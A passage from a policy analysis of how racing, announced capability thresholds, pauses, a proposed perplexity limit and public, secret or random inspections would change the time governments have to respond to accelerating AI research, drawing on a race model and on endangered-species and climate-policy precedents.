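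A step between the mildest and the strictest can add some time. If the late milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, Lifland's figures imply that Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day waiting period would add roughly one and a half to three months after it. The response that would otherwise be nine days late would then be ready with at least a month to spare, and an agency could lift the waiting period if the acceleration didn't come. A government with no preparation would still be more than nine months late.

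## How racing and announced thresholds shorten the interval

The lead times so far assume that companies work at the same speed regardless of whether a rival is close behind or a government has announced what it will do. Real companies are likely to react to both. Chan and colleagues expect automated AI research to give a company a major competitive edge. A company competing for that edge can move chips from its customers to its own research, test each model for less time, and let its researchers use new models sooner.

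In the closed-form model, these choices raise g, the growth rate of software. The time between two speedups is inversely proportional to g, so if g is 30% higher, going from 2x to 10x takes 5.1 months instead of 6.7. With λ at 1.40, a company would get about that increase just by raising the share of its chips that run AI researchers from 20% to 24%.

The 5.1-month figure assumes that racing had already raised the baseline pace, so 2x means twice that faster pace. If companies start racing only when the pace reaches 2x, the pace jumps immediately to 2.6x and reaches 10x 4.7 months later. In the earlier example, a government with a standing power and continuous reporting needed 4.3 months to detect and respond. Racing would cut its usable lead time from about ten weeks to between two and four, depending on when racing began.

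Testing takes up a larger share of each generation as the feedback loop gets shorter. Two weeks of tests are about a sixth of a three-month generation but nearly half of a one-month generation, so a company gains most from skipping them when progress is already fastest.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competitors will cut their precautions. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

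A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If μ is 2, the largest possible capability gap between teams is twice the advantage a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

Each team picks the level of safety that suits it best, given what the others do. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, the probability of disaster is:

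1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en

The paper derives longer formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, they give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
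| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding competitors usually makes a disaster more likely, because a team that will probably lose has little to lose by cutting safety. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and the best of many teams is rarely weak. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk of disaster is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

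Knowledge of rivals' capabilities also tends to raise the risk, because a leader who sees a close rival cuts precautions to stay in front. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so a team with no lead takes no precautions. But this knowledge can also lower the risk. With two teams, μ at 0.5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 78% if the teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know each other's.

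The model assumes that one winner takes everything, and the direction of the effects it predicts is more believable than the percentages. It also doesn't include calendar time, so it can't estimate a lead time. But precautions usually take time, so a race that reduces safety probably also shortens the interval.

Companies have a reason to report their pace to governments in confidence, because publishing it could intensify racing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who accepted that publishing the company's pretraining data would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern. Confidentiality would hide only some of a company's progress from competitors, since they can already test its released models.

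### When one company stops and its rivals don't

Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for six months. The rival reaches the leader's level in month 3 and keeps going. When the leader resumes in month 6, the best AI in the world is what the leader would have had in month 3. The six-month stop has held the frontier back by only three months, and the leader is now three months behind. If rivals keep their pace:

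delay to the frontier = the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Other estimates are similar. Nickel and Miller (2026), in *'It's a hurricane warning'*, reported in June that China would have a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos within 6 to 12 months at most. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, put the Chinese lag at several months or more. These figures limit what a 12-month stop could achieve:

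| Who stops for 12 months | Nearest rival still working | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| One American company | Another American company, 3 months behind | 3 months |
| All American companies | Chinese companies, 6 to 12 months behind | 6 to 12 months |
| All companies everywhere | None | 12 months |

A government that needs a 12-month delay therefore can't get it from one company, and might just get it from a national stop.

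However, Chinese companies might also slow down if American companies did. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues for estimating the gap that would exist in that case. Some Chinese capability comes from domestic chips, talent and data, but some depends on the United States, through smuggled chips or distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). If the pace of Chinese progress halved once American models stopped improving, a nine-month gap would take 18 months to close.

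Nobody knows the real fraction. The essay *America First* also argues that Chinese laboratories may depend too much on American models to overtake American laboratories, but it acknowledges that its evidence is mostly a few tweets and that American companies have adopted several techniques Chinese laboratories invented. The argument doesn't apply to an American rival three months behind, which has its own chips and research staff.

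In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions. It is much too small for the many years of slowdown that Lifland wants.

### Rushing to finish before a rule applies

Announcing a threshold can give companies another reason to hurry. The best evidence on this comes from American landowners. Under the Endangered Species Act, an owner may not damage habitat where a protected species lives, but may cut suitable trees before any animals arrive. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and in the mid-1990s protecting one colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber.

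*Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) studied 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina that surveyors visited in 1984 and 1990. It used the number of nearby woodpecker colonies as a measure of how likely restrictions were, and controlled for the age, species and value of the trees. A 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% chance of harvest with no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance with 171.

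Owners in areas with many colonies also cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger than owners in areas with few. Lueck and Michael doubt that every owner cut slightly earlier. If one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years.

One weakness in the result is that the number of colonies within five miles, which should matter most, had no statistically significant effect. Lueck and Michael suggest this is because the law already prohibited cutting on some of the closest plots. Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* supports their main finding, reporting that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut, and to clear the whole stand.

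Reactions to announcements can be much faster. In early 1999 North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, and within a few months landowners had drained 15 to 20 times as much as in a normal year. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) describes how residents of one town cut down mature pines after officials said they were mapping habitat. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) estimates that fear of habitat restrictions brought land development forward by about a year.

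The woodpecker effect didn't last. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little early cutting in the 1990s. In the meantime, the government had roughly halved the area that owners had to protect for each colony. From 1995 it also promised owners who protected their existing birds that they would face no further restrictions if more arrived. These changes may partly explain the decline in early cutting. If so, a lighter and more predictable rule causes less of a rush.

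The economist Hans-Werner Sinn described a similar problem in climate policy, the "green paradox", in which owners of coal and oil who expect stricter rules might sell more now. Tests have found small effects. Corrado Di Maria, Ian Lange and Edwin van der Werf studied the years between 1990, when the United States passed limits on sulphur dioxide from power plants, and 1995, when they took effect. Coal prices fell, as the theory predicts, but the economists found only some sign that plants burned more coal and no evidence that they burned more high-sulphur coal.

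A climate bill collapsed in the US Senate in 2010. Derek Lemoine estimated that anticipation of the bill had increased carbon dioxide emissions by more than 12 million tons, roughly 0.2% of the country's annual emissions.

Like the landowners, AI companies know more than the regulator and can act first. But an owner can cut down a forest in a week, while an AI company already running its chips near capacity has much less room to speed up, as does a coal mine working near capacity. Cutting the trees also frees the land from the rule for decades. Crossing an AI threshold early would bring a similar benefit only if the law exempted existing models, so a government can remove much of the incentive by refusing such exemptions. It can also apply a rule soon after announcing it.

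Averages over a thousand landowners may understate the danger, because a single AI company can advance the frontier. If each of six companies independently had a 10% chance of reacting strongly, the chance that at least one did would be 47%. Its rivals might then speed up to match it.

A government that expects AI companies to rush can set a lower threshold. If growth becomes 30% faster, the 12-month threshold for month-long tasks falls from 17 hours to about 8, and the 12-month threshold for an Automated Coder falls from an uplift of 4.6x to 3.2x. The 30% figure is illustrative, since nobody has measured how AI companies respond to an announced trigger.

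### Staying under the limit

A company can also respond by keeping the measured value just below the threshold. In France, where many labour rules start at 50 employees, far more firms have 49 employees than 50. With only a few AI companies, this would be hard to recognise, because any rising figure is just below the threshold at some point. The delay could still use up much of the warning time. In the closed-form model, if a company's reported pace stayed under 2x for three months after its real pace had passed that level, the real pace would be 3.1x when the trigger went off, and 10x would be 3.7 months away.

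Work can also move to whatever the rule doesn't measure, as most of the computing work did when OpenAI restricted its Astra model. This is the main objection to OpenAI's proposal for limiting AI capabilities.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up in AI capability. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

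Pachocki had already suggested basing common limits on perplexity, along with other measurements. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. A model with a perplexity of five is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among five equally likely options. Developers would commit not to go below a set perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

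The time before such a limit took effect could vary widely. Suppose companies agreed to set the limit at a loss 0.05 below OpenAI's present level. OpenAI would have taken more than two years to reach it at the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for the years before February 2026, but would take less than four months at the rate since then.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning and, if the scores are points on Epoch's index, equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. A limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement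 learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and would give them time to find better training methods.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. The study compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year, which was 52% of the rate at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%).

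If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. The nine and a half months that remained in November before AI could do month-long tasks would become about 18 months, or between 13 and 27 on Ivanov's interval. That is a large gain for a single rule, and would be just enough to cover an 18-month lag. The real gain would probably be smaller, because companies under a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning than Ivanov's data reflects. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

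Pachocki acknowledged that the measure misses progress outside pretraining and that comparing companies would be difficult. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a perplexity limit worse than other ways of slowing down but useful as part of a larger set of rules. They point out that such a limit is harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case, because it sets a specific number.

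Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate their computing power. This could cover some of the gaps in a perplexity limit, because it would show a large shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Allocation figures alone would miss gains in efficiency, but the perplexity limit would catch some of those. A company could still get around both rules with more efficient methods outside pretraining, but it would have fewer options.

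### Restraint that everyone can see

Public thresholds can also lengthen the interval. If every company stops for six months at the same level, the frontier is delayed by six months instead of three, and no company falls behind the others. Companies that know the threshold in advance can plan other uses for their staff and chips, so they can comply with an order sooner. In the race model, agreements and shared aims reduce enmity. Halving enmity lowered the risk from 42% to 23% for two teams that knew each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that keeping capabilities secret can prevent the trust that such agreements need.

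There is some evidence that companies copy each other's restraint. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said that other companies followed within a few months after Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy. He calls this kind of influence a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

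This account comes from a chief executive describing his own company, and the policies that followed set their thresholds at different levels. Amodei also accepts that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to lead, when it could set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that an example works from second place, though less powerfully. Meanwhile, METR estimates that Anthropic's own pace roughly doubled.

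If companies responded to an announced threshold by restoring their testing, and growth fell by 20%, going from 2x to 10x would take 8.3 months, compared with 5.1 months in the race. An announcement could lengthen or shorten this interval, probably depending on whether each company believes its rivals will have to obey the threshold too.

### Public, secret and random checks

A government could keep the threshold secret so that no company could aim just below it. But then companies couldn't plan for it or see that their rivals had stopped at the same point. Officials could also falsely claim that a company they disliked had crossed it. Secrecy also might not prevent a rush. Landowners in North Carolina cut their trees early because they didn't know whether endangered woodpeckers would settle there, which would have restricted logging.

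It makes more sense to publish the threshold and keep the test questions secret, as exam boards do. Companies would then know what level of capability brings restrictions but couldn't prepare their models for the specific questions.

The timing of checks involves a different trade-off. The table compares four checks a year on fixed dates with an average of four a year on completely random dates.

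| Timing | Average wait if a company crosses at an arbitrary moment | Wait if it crosses just after a check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| Random dates | 3 months | 3 months on average, with a 14% chance of more than 6 |

Random checks take twice as long on average as evenly spaced ones to detect that an honest company has crossed a threshold, because the gaps between them are sometimes long. They are no faster on average against a company that crosses right after a check. Their advantage is that a company can't prepare for a check it doesn't know is coming. Volkswagen's diesel cars met American emission limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road, which researchers discovered by testing the cars in ordinary driving.

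Random checks are therefore better for verifying a company's figures than for detecting a milestone. Continuous reporting could detect the milestone, and inspectors could arrive unannounced to compare the reports with the company's own records. If inspectors came four times a year on average, a company that sent false figures would have less than a 2% chance of going a year without a visit.
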